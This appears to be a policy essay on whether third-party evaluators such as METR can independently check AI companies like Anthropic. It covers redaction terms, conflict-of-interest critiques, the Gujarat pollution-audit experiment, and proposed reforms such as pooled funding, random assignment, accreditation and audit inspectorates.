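METR has worked with Anthropic under different redaction terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October for the embedded team rule out a veto and allow only narrow redactions. Under the terms described in METR's two November publications, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing information. These terms governed the assessment of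 AI-accelerated research, which had begun two months before the October announcement. That may be why the terms allowed broader redactions.

Under the older agreement, Anthropic had the most power over what METR published but redacted nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues had based their review only on Anthropic's internal risk report and described the review as relatively lightweight. In November, METR had seen training metrics and forecasts that competitors would want. METR stated in its spring Frontier Risk Report on four companies that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, nobody had redacted further information important to its conclusions. How much a company redacts therefore depends partly on how much it has shown the evaluator, and a report with no redactions may come from an evaluator who saw little.

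Even so, readers of the November assessment can't see some of the evidence behind METR's confidence that the acceleration is near two times. The public benchmark analysis alone couldn't rule out an acceleration of only 1.1 times. Anthropic also redacted an analysis of the bottlenecks that could slow further progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Those bottlenecks bear directly on whether recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems, will happen.

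Within these limits, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. This is a good reason to keep a training method out of a public document, but it isn't a reason to let Anthropic decide which details qualify.

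### The case against METR as a check

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, and Lilian Edwards, a scholar of internet law, have warned of capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of the organisation they oversee. This can happen without bribery, because an evaluator who spends a year among a company's engineers can come to see why their shortcuts seemed reasonable.

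*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) is much harsher and answers its own question "No." Gyges starts from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

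Gyges also objects to METR's funding. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept access and free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR's work and it uses company tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money, and traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

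The other objections concern size and power. METR had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government examiners.

Some of this is overstated. Gyges calls Anthropic's comparison with bank supervision a "malicious lie", but the article offers no evidence of an intention to deceive. An auditor also doesn't need as many staff as the company it examines, because auditors work from samples. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are hard to reconcile with the claim that METR was never meaningfully independent, though Gyges wrote in September and couldn't have known about the November findings. But METR's record can't show which questions its staff decided not to ask, and it is weak evidence of how they would behave if a finding threatened their access to the next model.

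The objection about power is much harder to answer. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. A team that uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and tools does depend on it operationally, at least while the project lasts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) replies in effect that keeping evaluators at a distance would be worse, because an outsider who tests only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier. This is a good reason both to let evaluators in and to make it difficult to remove them.

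OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Cool-off periods usually require people to wait before moving between an auditor and its client, so that the hope of a job offer doesn't influence the audit. They don't limit a company's power to end the audit.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have an outside firm measure their pollution every year. The plants used to choose and pay these firms. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative.

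The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant couldn't choose.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover the cost of doing the work properly.
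- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and took the same measurements again. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where an auditor would put an invented number to make it look plausible.

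Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Firms that worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. The better audits also led plants to pollute less. Their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Nobody has yet shown this kind of result for AI audits.

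### Smokestacks and AI companies

The Gujarat experiment applies best to ordinary products. Under New York City's law on hiring tools, each employer picks and pays its auditor, which was also the flaw in Gujarat's old system. The law also covers many employers and requires a figure that someone else can recalculate. The city could assign the auditors, pay them from a fee on employers and have a second team recompute a sample of the results from the original applicant records. This approach would also suit the loan assistant, since experienced staff can decide a sample of refusals again and compare the number of errors they find with the auditor's count.

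The comparison is weaker for frontier AI. An engineer can put a probe in a smokestack and get nearly the same reading as the auditor, but no instrument measures the pace of AI research, and members of METR's own team disagreed after seeing the same evidence. If a second team had estimated 1.4 instead of 2, that would not have shown that METR was careless or dishonest.

The small number of frontier companies is another problem. Suppose an audit firm examines 30 factories a year and falsifies three of the reports. If engineers back-check six of the 30 at random, they have about a 50% chance of catching at least one false report. If six frontier companies were each audited once a year, the same 20% rate would cover about one audit. Rechecking part of every audit would be better. If an audit contains 100 findings, ten of them false, a second team that rechecks 20 at random has about a 90% chance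 of catching at least one false finding.

Plants in Gujarat also faced a regulator that could shut them down, so an honest report had consequences. The experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, pay or back-checks. A government that copied only the central fund might get much less of the improvement.

The biggest difference is that Gujarat's auditors depended mainly on the plants' money, whereas METR and Transluce have already refused payment but still need the companies' permission to do their work. The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's reform would be a rule requiring AI companies to admit whichever qualified evaluator an outside body sends.

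### Changing who pays, assigns and inspects

**Pooled funding** is the easiest reform to afford. Brundage and colleagues put the price of a moderate audit at $1 million or more, so one a year for each of six companies would take a fund of at least $6 million, a tiny sum for these companies. The fund would need a board that the companies didn't control, or evaluators would depend on all six instead of one. Donations are also a kind of pooled funding, but they have a weakness when some donors have invested in the companies, as Gyges's complaint shows. A levy set by law would avoid this problem.

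If a third party assigned evaluators, a company could not choose the one it finds most agreeable. Only a handful of teams are capable of this work, so a pure lottery might send biologists to test a company's computer security. The assigning body could list the teams that have the right skills and no conflict of interest, then draw one at random. It would also need to protect the evaluator's access for a fixed period, say two years, and allow removal only for a stated cause such as a leak. The Illinois law will make it harder for a company to go without an auditor, but a company that can choose its auditor can still replace a strict one.

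Accreditation addresses competence more than independence. An accrediting body could check that evaluators know how tests go wrong, protect confidential information and disclose conflicts of interest. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. But accredited auditors can still want to please whoever hires them. Accrediting too early could also lock in weak methods, because accreditors would have to define good practice while researchers still disagree about it.

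The UK government's assurance roadmap takes this danger seriously. It leaves formal certification of assurance professionals until after a consortium has done groundwork on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and the information auditors need. The government also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. Starting with this groundwork makes sense for a young market of more than 500 firms, but a voluntary code would do little to help an evaluator whose client refuses to open its logs.

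The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for their work, covering independence, access and transparency. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Readers could then compare two assessments and see, for instance, that one evaluator chose its own tests while the other ran the company's. If every respected evaluator refused to work below the minimum, a company that wanted a credible name on its report would have to meet it. The standard would fail if a company could find an evaluator willing to work below the minimum whose report looked much the same to customers.

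The closest equivalent to Gujarat's back-checks is a body that inspects the auditors. The US Congress created one for financial audits, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Listed companies still hire and pay their accountants, but the board re-examines a selection of the audits and can punish a firm for bad work. Manheim and colleagues want similar boards to set standards for AI audits. An AI inspectorate would need staff who could repeat an evaluator's analysis. They would come from the same small group of experts as the evaluators, and many would know each other.

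Such a body could also deal with the redactions. Under the November terms, Anthropic decided what to remove from METR's assessment, and METR could only report that something was missing. An inspector with a duty of secrecy could read the full version and rule on each proposed cut, asking whether a competitor could use the information and whether METR could publish a vaguer version. The inspector could then give the complete evidence to a second team that hadn't seen METR's estimate. If that team also arrived at a figure near two, the public would have a reason to believe it without seeing any trade secrets. The United States has no such inspector for AI, and Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A subpoena could produce this assessment, but someone would have to request each later one separately.
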